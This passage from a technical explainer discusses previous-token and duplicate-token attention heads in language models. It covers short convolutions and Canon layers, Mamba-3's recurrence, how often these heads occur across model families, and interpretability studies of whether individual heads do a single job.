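$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad \text{output}_t = S_t q_t.$$

Here $\alpha_t$ makes older information fade. If the model stores A's value with A's key, a later query for A retrieves A again. To retrieve B, it has to store B's value with A's key:

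$$\left(v_B k_A^{\top}\right) q_A = v_B \left(k_A^{\top} q_A\right).$$

H3, a recurrent architecture from 2022, builds in the previous-token step with a shift operation that brings earlier keys forward before multiplying them by the current values. Mamba and later linear-attention models use a short convolution, a learned weighted sum over the last few tokens. RWKV, another recurrent architecture, uses a simpler operation called token shift, which blends each input with the previous one before computing keys, values and other quantities.

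The modded-nanogpt speed runs, in which participants try to train a small GPT-2-style model as quickly as possible, use a similar step called smear. It adds part of the previous token's embedding to the current token's once, before the first layer.

| Design | What it mixes | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV token shift | Inputs to the projections | $\mu \odot x_t + (1 - \mu) \odot x_{t-1}$ |
| Short convolution of width 4 | Outputs of the projections | $\sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \odot u_{t-s}$ |
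| modded-nanogpt smear | Token embeddings | $x_t + \lambda\, \sigma(w^{\top} x_t)\, x_{t-1}$ |

The symbol $\odot$ means that each entry of the vector has its own weight, so some entries can carry mostly the current token and others mostly the previous one. This keeps the two partly separate, whereas a single weight for the whole vector mixes them in the same proportion in every entry. Allen-Zhu found that adding the last three tokens with single weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 could make a model worse, while fixed random weights for each entry improved it considerably.

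In Allen-Zhu's tests, removing the short convolution from Mamba2 lowered its performance to about the level of gated linear attention (GLA) without a convolution, both on artificial tasks and in language models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. Most of Mamba2's advantage over GLA in those tests therefore came from the convolution's local mixing rather than from Mamba2's more elaborate recurrence.

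### Canon layers

Allen-Zhu uses the name Canon layers for short convolutions placed throughout a network, after the musical form in which a melody returns at fixed delays. Each one adds a weighted sum of the current token and the three before it to the existing vector:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{s=0}^{3} w_s \odot h_{t-s}.$$

Canon layers can go in four places in a transformer layer: before attention; after the query, key and value projections; before the MLP; and inside the MLP. Each placement helped on artificial tasks, and using several helped more. Training was slower and less stable without the residual term $h_t$.

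One of these tasks requires a model to follow a chain of links in the prompt without writing down the intermediate steps. On one version, a 12-layer rotary model had almost zero accuracy at four links, but with Canon layers its accuracy exceeded 50 percent at eight links.

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2026) tested the layers in ordinary pretraining. The table compares Llama-style models trained on 1 trillion tokens, with the standard model's score first. The last column shows how many fewer tokens the Canon model needed to match the standard model's final score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving.

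| Parameters | Average of 13 benchmarks | MMLU | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 57.7 → 58.9 | 44.5 → 47.0 | 25% |
| 3 billion | 62.3 → 63.8 | 53.2 → 56.1 | 32% |
| 8 billion | 66.9 → 67.7 | 60.6 → 62.4 | 28% |

At every size, the worst Canon run had a higher benchmark average than the best standard run, although Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate rather than the random seed. Canon layers add at most 0.15 percent to the parameters. With optimized code, they made training steps 2.1 to 3.3 percent slower in a test on a 4-billion-parameter model.

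The two sets of models also differ in position encoding. The Canon models apply RoPE to only a quarter of each head's dimensions, while the standard models apply it to all of them. Allen-Zhu chose this combination because it worked better in the earlier experiments, but the gains in the table therefore can't be credited to local mixing alone.

The recurrent models in the same study don't have this problem, because they have no explicit position encoding. They already had one short convolution per layer, and Allen-Zhu added the other three. The study used improved versions of GLA and Gated DeltaNet, which corrects what its matrix already stores for a key instead of just adding to it. At 1.3 billion parameters, the added convolutions raised the benchmark average by 2.8 points for GLA and 1.4 for Gated DeltaNet, and left it unchanged for Mamba2. At 8 billion, the changes were 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1.

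With the added layers, GLA and Gated DeltaNet also had nearly identical training losses. Allen-Zhu concludes that much of the extra machinery in Gated DeltaNet and Mamba2 may mainly provide local mixing. This is plausible for the skills the benchmarks measure, but Allen-Zhu warns that similar scores may only mean that a test can't distinguish two models. Gated DeltaNet also kept a one-point lead on MMLU at 8 billion parameters.

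Larger transformers have started to use short convolutions too. Inkling, an open model with 975 billion parameters, applies them to keys and values, and Marin 535B-A23B applies them to keys. Both models also apply them to the outputs of attention and MLP layers.

### How Mamba-3 replaces the convolution

*Mamba-3* (2026) describes a newer member of the Mamba family that drops the separate short convolution. It instead adds the previous input directly to the recurrence:

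$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + (1 - \lambda_t)\,\Delta_t \alpha_t\, B_{t-1} x_{t-1} + \lambda_t \Delta_t\, B_t x_t.$$

The vector $B_t$ acts as a key, $x_t$ as a value, and $C_t$ as a query. The model computes $\lambda_t$, which lies between 0 and 1, from the input. Setting $\lambda_t$ to 1 gives the Mamba-2 recurrence.

If $\alpha$, $\Delta$ and $\lambda$ stay constant, we can add up each token's contributions. A token $d$ places back then has a weight of

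$$\Delta \alpha^d \quad \text{for } d \ge 1, \qquad \lambda \Delta \quad \text{for } d = 0.$$

In Mamba-2, the current token always has the largest weight. When $\lambda$ is near zero, Mamba-3 can give the current token almost no weight, which leaves the previous token with the largest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the previous token then has 90 percent of the total weight. The low weight on the current token resembles the dip at the current token in head 2.2 of GPT-2 small.

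These weights are still multiplied by the match between $C_t$ and each $B$, which depends on the tokens. Mamba-3 adds learned biases to $B$ and $C$, which together with the new recurrence make the short convolution unnecessary. The biases plausibly help by giving the match a constant part, so distance alone can determine more of the result. Large biases in Qwen2.5's queries and keys could have a similar effect.

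Still, the new recurrence stores $B_{t-1}$ with $x_{t-1}$ and $B_t$ with $x_t$, and never the previous token's key $B_{t-1}$ with the current token's value $x_t$. A convolution on the keys alone would create that pairing, so the recurrence is not equivalent to one. For induction, Mamba-3 would still need an earlier layer to act as a previous-token head.

### Fixed attention patterns and lookup tables

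Translation researchers tested a more direct substitute before most of this work. Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020) replaced all but one of the attention heads in each encoder layer with fixed patterns, including attention to the previous token and to the next one. Translation quality did not suffer, and it improved by up to 3 BLEU points when training data were scarce. You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) replaced all self-attention heads with fixed bell-shaped patterns centered on or next to the current token, with little loss of quality.

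These experiments show that learned self-attention often wasn't necessary for translation. They are weaker evidence about language models that have to perform induction, because a translation model's decoder can still search the source sentence through separate cross-attention heads. You et al. found that fixing those heads reduced translation quality much more than fixing self-attention did.

A fixed previous-token head is also useful in theoretical work. For an induction task, *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) uses a local head that can attend only to the previous token. This restriction lets the head provide the first token of each pair without any position encoding.

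N-gram lookup tables replace a different part of the process. Engram, a module DeepSeek introduced in January 2026, uses the last two or three tokens to look up learned vectors in large tables. A gate then uses the current context to control how much of the result enters the residual stream.

A table can give "sap" followed by "iens" its own vector immediately, so the model doesn't need an attention head to combine the pieces and an MLP to recognize them. With a convolution, the model still needs the MLP. But the table is less suitable for induction, because the vectors for "A B" and "A C" may have nothing in common. A later head would then have no consistent feature to use to attend to any token that follows A. A previous-token head or a shifted key provides that feature.

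### Whether learned previous-token heads become unnecessary

When a model improves after one of these changes, we learn that mixing neighboring tokens is useful. The improvement alone doesn't show that the new part does the same job as a learned previous-token head.

The best evidence that the convolution takes over some of the work of previous-token heads comes from Allen-Zhu's models without position encodings. These models had almost zero accuracy on the artificial tasks, but with Canon layers they performed about as well as rotary models with Canon layers. A single attention layer without position encodings can't reliably find the previous token, so the convolution gives these models something they otherwise lack.

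Other results suggest that Canon layers do more than save the model from learning one early previous-token head. When Allen-Zhu put them only in the first block, the model gained just a small fraction of the improvement in following chains of links. If replacing that head were the main benefit, the first block should have provided much more of the improvement. In some cases, the layers made no difference on questions with a single link but greatly improved performance on those with 2 to 16. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that local connections help training adjust earlier layers and earlier tokens together, so the model learns each longer chain faster.

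A convolution is also less selective than many learned heads, because its weight for each distance does not depend on the tokens. Head 0.7 of GPT-2 small, for example, gives more attention to a nearby token that fits the current one. A model with a convolution might still benefit from learning such a head.

We can't tell from benchmark scores whether previous-token heads disappear. We would have to compare attention patterns in matched models with and without the added part. Even then, the offset score could be misleading. In a model with shifted values, a head that attends entirely to the current position can copy the previous token's value. Its score would be high at offset 0 and zero at offset 1, although it moves the same information as a previous-token head.

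## How often these heads occur across models

Attention to neighboring tokens was one of the first patterns researchers found in trained transformers. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, studied translation models and called a head positional if its highest attention weight fell at the same relative position at least 90 percent of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or the next token. (The heads were in the encoder, which has no causal mask, so they could look ahead.)

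*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads text in both directions. Of the 144 heads in its base version, four gave more than half of their attention to the previous token on average, and five gave more than half to the next token.

These two criteria can classify the same head differently. A head that always gave 0.2 of its attention to the previous token and at most 0.1 to any other would be positional by the first criterion but fall far short of the second.

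### From one head to nearly half the model

GPT-2 small also has 144 heads. The forum post on its position vectors reports that 69 of them, or 48 percent, attend more on average to the previous token than to the token at any other offset. This is a very loose definition of a previous-token head, because a head could meet it with 5 percent of its attention on the previous token and 4 percent on the one before.

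Heads 2.2, 3.3 and 4.11 would all count as previous-token heads under the criterion from the BERT study, since 2.2 and 3.3 give the previous token about two-thirds of their attention. Only 4.11 would count if the threshold were 99 percent.

Ranking heads by score avoids a threshold but doesn't measure how common a type of head is. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew their previous-token labels from the ten highest-scoring heads, which every model has, regardless of how many of its heads attend mainly to the previous token.

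### Counts in models of about 1 billion parameters

In a single-author preprint, Xu counted previous-token heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu measured selectivity (attention to the target position relative to a baseline) at the last token of 256-token sequences made mostly of random tokens. A head qualified if its selectivity was at least 100 for the previous token and lower for the five other patterns tested, which include attention to the first token and to the current one.

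If the baseline is the average attention to each other position, as the reported values suggest, a selectivity of $s$ corresponds to an attention weight of

$$\frac{s}{s + 255}.$$

A threshold of 100 then requires 28 percent of the head's attention, and a threshold of 50 requires 16 percent.

| Model | All heads | Selectivity of at least 50 | Selectivity of at least 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 13 | 8 |
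| OLMo 1B | 256 | 11 | 9 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 256 | 12 | 8 |

Pythia 1B, OLMo and OLMoE have similar numbers of previous-token heads, but OLMo and OLMoE have twice as many heads in total, so the proportion in those two models is about half as large.

In smaller models, Xu looked for previous-token heads only among those that ranked highest on a separate measure of specialization, with a threshold of 30. Xu found 9 in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model, 9 in Pythia 160M and 25 in Pythia 410M, which is between 6 and 7 percent of all heads in each model.

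A head's label can also depend on the position in the sequence where Xu measured its attention. In the GPT-2-style model, seven of the nine previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions.

Xu also reports that each of these three smaller models has exactly one head with extreme selectivity, between about 24,000 and 82,000. By the formula above, these heads give the previous token about 99 percent or more of their attention, like head 4.11 of GPT-2 small. Xu suggests that having exactly one such head may be a regularity of the architecture, but the larger models don't fit this pattern. Pythia 1B has two heads with selectivities above a million. OLMoE's top three heads have selectivities from about 2,100 to 5,200, which means they give the previous token 89 to 95 percent of their attention.

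### Counts in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters

Adding up the heads that Cheng and colleagues list for real documents, with their threshold of 0.1, gives these totals:

| Offset | Gemma-7B (448 heads) | Llama3-8B (1,024 heads) | Qwen2.5-7B (784 heads) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 61 | 23 |
| 1 | 39 | 50 | 86 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 43 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The totals are best read as minimums, because Cheng and colleagues describe the list as complete in one place and as a subset in another. The same head can appear in several rows. For example, 32 of Qwen's 43 heads at offset 2 also pass at offset 1.

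Previous-token heads make up 9 percent of all heads in Gemma, 5 percent in Llama and 11 percent in Qwen. We can't compare these figures directly with Xu's, because the prompts, thresholds and rules for mixed heads all differ.

The two sets of counts show that previous-token heads recur in the GPT-2, Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at sizes from 124 million to about 8 billion parameters. They don't show that the number or proportion of these heads is stable across models. Xu's counts are the most consistent, at 8 or 9 heads per model, but they cover only three models, each from a single training run, at one threshold. None of the counts covers the largest recent models.

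### Whether heads are the right unit

Part of the difference between Gemma, Llama and Qwen may come from how their heads share keys. Each head in Gemma-7B computes its own keys, while groups of four neighboring heads share keys in Llama3-8B and groups of seven share them in Qwen2.5-7B. If the shared keys are nearly constant across tokens, every head in the group already meets part of the condition for attending at a fixed offset. In layer 21 of Qwen, for example, five of the seven heads in one group pass the threshold at offset 1.

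If we count sets of keys instead of heads, the totals at offset 1 are 39 for Gemma, 35 for Llama and 41 for Qwen. The similarity could easily be a coincidence, because the models have very different numbers of key sets in total. Qwen's 86 heads share 41 sets of keys, so they are not 86 independent solutions.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model in which even heads with separate labels share a mechanism. Head 1.1 gives most of its attention to the previous token, and many other heads give it a substantial share. Dividing the model's weights into smaller components revealed one query component and one key component in layer 1 that together produce this behavior across several heads. Removing their interaction eliminated attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly or moderately. A count of heads in such a model would therefore include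 the same mechanism several times.

### Duplicate-token heads

Duplicate-token heads appear to be much rarer, although no one seems to have published a count across many models. Yamagiwa and colleagues remeasured GPT-2 small and list three (0.1, 0.5 and 3.0). They note that the model has many more previous-token and induction heads.

Xu's screen includes the duplicate-token pattern, and its test sequences always end in a repeated token. Yet none of the 30 highest-ranked heads in each of the three models (the GPT-2-style model, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M) received that label. The screen may have missed some duplicate-token heads, because it gives each head only the label with the highest selectivity. A duplicate-token head that slightly favors the current token over the earlier copy would be labeled as attending to the current token. Between 9 and 14 of the 30 heads in each model have this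 current-token label.

Larger models also contain duplicate-token heads. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) classifies head 0.2 of Pythia 1B as one. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) finds heads that begin as induction heads and become duplicate-token heads later in training. Removing these heads still harms induction, so a count of induction heads based on final attention patterns would miss some that induction depends on.

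The number of duplicate-token heads also depends on how broadly we define them. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026) studies heads in three sizes of GPT-2 and in Pythia-160M that test whether a token has occurred before. It treats them as a separate type, called Bloom filter heads after a data structure that tests whether an item belongs to a set, but a broader definition of duplicate-token heads might include them.

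### Whether the heads sit in early layers

Descriptions of previous-token heads often place them in early layers. Xu finds that they are concentrated in layers 0 to 3 of the three models with about 1 billion parameters. The lists from Cheng and colleagues show a weaker version of the same tendency:

| Heads at offset 1 | Gemma-7B | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first quarter of the layers | 56% | 34% | 50% |
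| In the second half of the layers | 33% | 42% | 37% |

If the heads were spread evenly across layers, the first row would be 25 percent and the second 50 percent. The heads are more common in early layers, but in every model at least a third of them are in the second half.

The most selective heads are often in the middle or later layers. In OLMo, which has 16 layers, the most selective previous-token head is 11.10. Its selectivity is 10,477, which is 16 times that of head 0.5, the next most selective. OLMoE also has 16 layers, and its most selective head is 8.10.

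In Qwen, head 21.15, in the 22nd of 28 layers, has the highest score at offset 1. It scores 0.699, compared with 0.655 for the best first-layer head. Cheng and colleagues call it 21.5 in one passage, but this is probably a typing error, because their table and list of heads both give 21.15 and neither includes 21.5. In BERT, the four previous-token heads were in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8 of 12, counted from one.

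Xu's method may also exaggerate the concentration in early layers. In all three models, no head in layers 0 or 1 had attention to the first token as its main pattern at any checkpoint. Such heads are very common in later layers. By the end of OLMo's training, they make up at least 14 of the 16 heads in every layer from 2 to 14. If a later head attends to both the first and the previous token, the method is therefore likely to label it a first-token head and leave it out of the count of previous-token heads. Head 4.1 of Pythia 1B, for instance, has a selectivity of 73 for the previous token, but 1,433 for the first.

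### Whether the heads have the same role

Heads with similar attention patterns may still have different functions in different models. Xu tested this by removing all heads that passed the threshold of 100. Accuracy on an artificial induction task fell from 4.05 percent to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00 percent to zero in OLMo and from 4.80 to 0.30 percent in OLMoE, as we would expect if induction depends on previous-token heads in all three.

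However, the starting accuracies are very low. OLMo's 1 percent is only 20 correct answers out of 2,000 test sequences. Removing randomly chosen heads also reduced OLMoE's accuracy to 1.30 percent, which accounts for most of the drop. Xu reports identical random-removal results as a control for the induction heads, but there are only three or four of those, mostly in different layers. The randomly chosen heads may therefore not match the previous-token heads in number or layer.

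On other tasks, the effects differ sharply between models. In a later paper, Xu replaced the outputs of the same kind of heads with their averages and measured how often the model's most probable next token was correct. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Giving a year later than the one in the prompt | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
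| Recalling which city a person lives in | −6 | −32 | −38 |

Name completion nearly fails in Pythia without these heads but improves in the other two models. OLMoE may have improved mainly because removing the heads made words other than the two names less likely, not because the heads had interfered with the choice between names. Before the removal, OLMoE already ranked the right name above the wrong one on 99.6 percent of prompts, but on about 41 percent it ranked some other word, such as a function word, above both.

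These experiments also need better controls, because a single random comparison can be misleading. Xu repeated the random removals ten times for several other groups of heads. In OLMo, removing five random first-layer heads reduced accuracy at continuing sequences such as days of the week by 57.5 points on average. OLMo's and OLMoE's previous-token groups both include first-layer heads, so some of the damage in the table could come from disrupting early processing in general.

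Even so, general disruption wouldn't easily explain why name completion requires this kind of head in Pythia but not in OLMo. The evidence for a shared role is therefore limited to induction, where it agrees with the known circuit but comes from small effects.

Xu proposes that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, rely on previous-token heads for many tasks. On three of OLMoE's four tasks, removing these heads did more damage than removing the task-specific heads. But OLMoE is the only mixture-of-experts model in the study, and the city task gave the same result in OLMo, which uses all its parameters for every token.

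## Whether each head does a single job

A label such as "previous-token head" can suggest any of three things about a head: that its attention pattern is nearly the same on every text, that its output serves a single purpose, or that a simple description of it is accurate enough to replace it in the model without much loss.

A head can do a single job in one sense but not in another. Head 10.7 of GPT-2 small attends to different places in different texts, but according to *Copy Suppression*, it has one main role, which is to make the model less likely to repeat a word it was about to copy. That description explains 76.9 percent of the head's effect. Head 0.7 of Gemma 7B nearly always attends to the previous token, but its attention pattern doesn't show how many purposes its output serves.

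### Replacing parts of an induction circuit

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tested how much of an induction circuit a simple description can replace. They used a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Head 0.0 is its previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 are its induction heads. The model adds position vectors to the query and key inputs but not to the value inputs.

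In the simple account of induction, the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token's embedding, their values only on the attended token's embedding, and their keys only on what head 0.0 copied from the previous token.

The method, called causal scrubbing, tests such claims on the principle that if part of the computation is irrelevant, running it on an unrelated text should not make the model's predictions worse. The researchers gave each path through the model its own input, using the real text for the paths claimed to be important and a randomly chosen text for all the others.

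They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction is especially helpful. The original model had a loss of 0.160. Running the induction heads entirely on unrelated text raised it to 0.213, so the heads' benefit is 0.053. The share of this benefit that an account keeps is

$$\frac{0.213 - \text{loss with the account's replacements}}{0.053}.$$

In a strict test of head 0.0, information from the real text could reach the keys only through this head, and only from the previous position. The head's attention weights came from the unrelated text, so they couldn't respond to the real one. With this replacement, the model kept 79 percent of the benefit, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.171. When the researchers simplified the queries and values as well, it kept only 35 percent.

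They then made the account more accurate in several steps. The table shows what percentage of the benefit remained when they applied each version to one input of the induction heads or to all three.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Include every first-layer head, with attention weights from unrelated text | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
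| Also let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also run head 0.0 and three same-token heads normally | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Instead, treat the same-token heads as attending to the current token | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
| Also allow for exceptions in head 0.0 | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

The first improvement works because several first-layer heads attend heavily to the current token. These heads change the token's representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads can learn to read the changed version. The simple account removes this change and leaves only the original embedding.

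Adding the last three tokens helps because the induction heads match more than one token. When "Dursley" appears again, for example, both "D" and "urs" match.

### Where head 0.0 departs from its rule

The 79 percent result ignores variation in the attention of head 0.0 and removes every other source of information from the keys. The second simplification seems to matter more. In the later results, adding the missing sources raises the figure for the keys from 79 to 91 percent, while allowing for exceptions in head 0.0 raises it by another 3 points.

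Those exceptions depend on particular tokens. The model's tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and at "ve" in "I've", head 0.0 skips both and attends to "I". When the previous token is "a" or "an", the head tends to attend two places back. At a period or the word "to", it attends more than usual to the current token.

To test whether these exceptions matter, the researchers classified each position as typical or atypical. They still took head 0.0's attention weights from another text, but now from a position of the same class. This rule groups all the exceptions together, even though the head attends to different places in different cases, so the 3-point gain probably understates their importance.

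The same-token heads (0.1, 0.2 and 0.5) can be replaced even though their attention patterns aren't fixed. Head 0.2 attends from "Democratic" to every earlier copy of the word. Its average pattern over many texts describes this poorly, because the copies can be anywhere. But the value vectors in the first layer contain no position information, so attending to an earlier copy gives the same output as attending to the current token. Treating all three heads as attending to the current token kept 97 percent of the benefit on the query side, compared with 98 percent when they ran normally.

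This replacement would work less well in GPT-2 small, where an earlier copy has a different position vector. Even in the two-layer model, the replacement covers only what the induction heads need. Head 0.2 also attends from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which probably serves some other purpose.

The account that keeps 91 percent is the most accurate but the least specific, because it runs four first-layer heads without simplifying them. The account that keeps 86 percent is more informative about how the circuit works.

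### Counting errors on every token

An average loss can hide mistakes. If a replacement raises the loss by 0.5 on one token and lowers it by 0.5 on another, the average doesn't change, although both predictions do. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a text that mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", induction predicts "Folk", so a model that is worse at induction has a lower loss on "Jazz".

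They therefore measured the absolute change in loss on each token, and they included all tokens rather than only those suited to induction. The model they studied had the same design as Redwood's earlier one, and its previous-token and induction heads had the same numbers. By this measure, the simple account explained 28.2 percent of the induction heads' effect, and their final account explained 73.5 percent.

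With head 0.0 as the only source of the keys, the figure was about 53 percent, even though the head's attention was not restricted. The shortfall must therefore come from losing the information that other heads supply, such as head 0.6, which attends to several recent tokens.

The last improvement, from 55.2 to 73.5 percent, came from allowing for a second behavior in induction head 1.5. Besides performing induction, this head seems to attend to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur and to copy them regardless of what came before, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call "parroting". A low score for the simple account is therefore only weak evidence against head 0.0 doing a single job, because part of the error comes from head 1.5, which reads head 0.0's output.

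### One head with three behaviors

A head can also follow different rules on different kinds of text. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head in an early layer of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that earlier research had identified as measuring the width of a line of text. When they examined the head on a broad range of text, they found three behaviors:

| Current token | Attends to | Apparent purpose |
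|---|---|---|
| "776" in "1776" | "1" | Joining a year |
| "ability" in "interpretability" | "interpret" | Joining a word |
| A newline | The previous newline | Measuring line width |

The head acts like a previous-token head on years and split words, and like a duplicate-token head on newlines. It would probably get a low score for either pattern on random tokens, which rarely form a year or a word and include few newlines. Head 0.10 of GPT-2 small similarly stands out on repeated names but not on random tokens.

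Luger and colleagues checked whether the head itself treats these cases differently. They collected its queries, keys and outputs for token pairs that produced large outputs, and plotted each set along the directions in which it varied most. The years, split words and newlines formed separate clusters in all three plots.

This makes it likely that the head has several unrelated behaviors, although Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses rather than proof. Vectors can differ in directions that don't affect the attention score. A more direct test would be to construct three heads with one behavior each and check whether together they reproduce the original. No one seems to have done this.

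Even the rule for years is incomplete. When Luger and colleagues tried every year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986, although individual examples suggest that it joins them all. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and the researchers found no explanation for the cutoff.

An attention head can write in many directions, so it could use a different one for each of its behaviors, which would allow later components to respond to each separately. An MLP neuron can write in only one direction, so its output alone doesn't indicate which of several patterns activated it. Luger and colleagues have not determined whether this head uses a separate direction for each behavior.

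Another head has a broader job than was first thought. Earlier work described it as selecting the answer to a multiple-choice question, but on ordinary text it also retrieves information in dialogues and sentiment classification, apparently by finding content that the model has marked as relevant and copying it. Its queries, keys and outputs don't form separate clusters. Luger and colleagues think it probably has a single job, but they don't have a description precise enough to test.

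Labeling a head by its strongest attention pattern can also hide a second role. In Pythia 1B, Xu found that the three heads with the strongest induction pattern accounted for 94 percent of the effect on induction. The rest came from heads with a weaker induction pattern, which probably also attend to the first token.

### What the heads of GPT-2 small write

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) uses sparse autoencoders to survey the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each output as a sum of a few of them. A feature might be active when the current token follows "Dave", or when the text is about pets.

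They trained one autoencoder for each layer, using the outputs of all 12 heads side by side, before the output matrix combines them. Each feature $d_i$ therefore has a separate section $d_{i,k}$ for each head $k$. The head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|}.$$

For every head, one of the researchers inspected the ten features with the highest share and judged whether they had a common theme.

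| Top ten features | Heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|
| All related | 14 | 9.7% |
| Related, with one or two exceptions | 8 | 5.5% |
| Two clear groups | 4 | 2.7% |
| Several unrelated groups | 118 | 81.9% |

The estimate that about 90 percent of the heads have multiple roles includes every head below the top row. Previous-token and duplicate-token heads fit a single role better than most. All ten features of head 4.11 fit the previous-token role, while nine of ten for head 0.5 and eight of ten for head 3.0 fit the duplicate-token role. However, the top six features of head 0.1, another duplicate-token head, were all versions of the word "of", and the survey describes head 4.7 only as a weak or nonstandard duplicate-token head.

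The result for 4.11 is limited evidence that it has a single job. Ten features are a small sample, and a head's most prominent role could account for all ten even if the head had others. The method also favors features that come mainly from one head, so it misses work that several heads share. Finding unrelated features among a head's ten is stronger evidence that it has multiple roles. An independent test supported the survey's result for one late head, 10.2. Removing it did more damage than removing any other head in its layer on two unrelated tasks, copying digits and completing web addresses.

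The count also depends on how broadly we define a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the general context of a passage, but Kissane and colleagues classified the head as having multiple roles because some of the contexts were unrelated. "Copying information about the previous token" is also a broad description, since that token could be any of about 50,000.

*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes a two-week project that applied the same method to queries and keys. In the previous-token head of a two-layer model, nearly every feature corresponded to a single position, as in the textbook lookup table. About ten of roughly 250 features depended on tokens instead. One key feature responded to beginnings of words such as "scr" and "gr", and its best-matching query feature responded to endings such as "er" and "ist". The head therefore seems to join some word pieces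 as well as follow its positional rule. In head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, the features were less precise, each covering 10 to 20 positions.

### Differences between heads with the same label

Kissane and colleagues also found that two induction heads in the same layer behave differently. Head 5.5 attends to the expected token about equally well whether one or several preceding tokens match. Head 5.1's average attention to that token is below 0.3 when one token matches and above 0.7 when two or more do. The researchers then took passages of real text where several tokens matched and changed an earlier token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43.

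This is good evidence that GPT-2 small can match longer contexts, and it is consistent with the need for the last three tokens in Redwood's two-layer model. It doesn't show which earlier heads supply the extra tokens.

The survey also changes the explanation of what duplicate-token and induction heads contribute to name completion. Earlier tests suggested that they pass on the distance between the two copies of "John". Kissane and colleagues instead found features that depend on whether the first copy came before or after "and". One of these, in the layer with duplicate-token head 3.0, is active mainly when the first copy came just after "and" or "or".

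To test this, they replaced the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John", where the induction heads write their signal. The replacements came from sentences with different names and extra words before and between the two copies of the name. The model kept 93 percent of its preference for the right name, measured relative to removing these outputs, as long as the first copy stayed on the same side of "and". When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept about 43 percent. The signal therefore depends much more on this word than on distance. This shows that a duplicate-token head can attend by a simple rule and still write quite specific information about the earlier copy's context.

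### Behavior spread over several heads

A head may also do only part of a job. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer transformer with a modified dictionary method (*Progress on Attention*, a 2025 Anthropic update). In this method, each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a weighted sum of the patterns of all heads in a layer.

A version trained for comparison allowed each feature to use only one head. It usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Some disadvantage is expected, because a feature that can combine heads can also use just one. But the single-head features were also harder to interpret, and more of them connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Both results suggest that some behavior is spread across heads.

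One common type of feature gives positive weight to the current token and negative weight to the previous one. It could signal a change from one token to the next, much as an edge detector finds changes in brightness in an image. Jermyn and colleagues don't know what the model uses it for. If such features are real, some of previous-token heads' output matters only in comparison with the output of other heads.

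They also found signs that layers share features. A dictionary trained on the value vectors of two layers together needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries with the same error.

Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat these results as preliminary. A year later, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some behaviors exist only across several heads, but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model. The previous-token mechanism that several heads share in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doesn't qualify, because the behavior is also visible in individual heads.

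### A fixed pattern with many uses

Fixed attention patterns are common, but they don't necessarily show that many heads have simple jobs. *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) replaced the changing attention patterns of pretrained models with constant matrices. In about 90 percent of these matrices, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbors, and about 40 percent of heads gave most of their attention to special marker tokens. Most of the patterns spread attention over several tokens, so they don't follow a strict previous-token rule.

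A fixed pattern is also weak evidence of a head's purpose, because the value vectors still change with the text. A head with a perfect previous-token pattern passes on the value vector from one position earlier. One later component could use it to recognize a word, another to perform induction, and a third to detect a repeated name. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small contributes to both induction and name completion, although its pattern is nearly fixed except when two identical tokens occur in a row.

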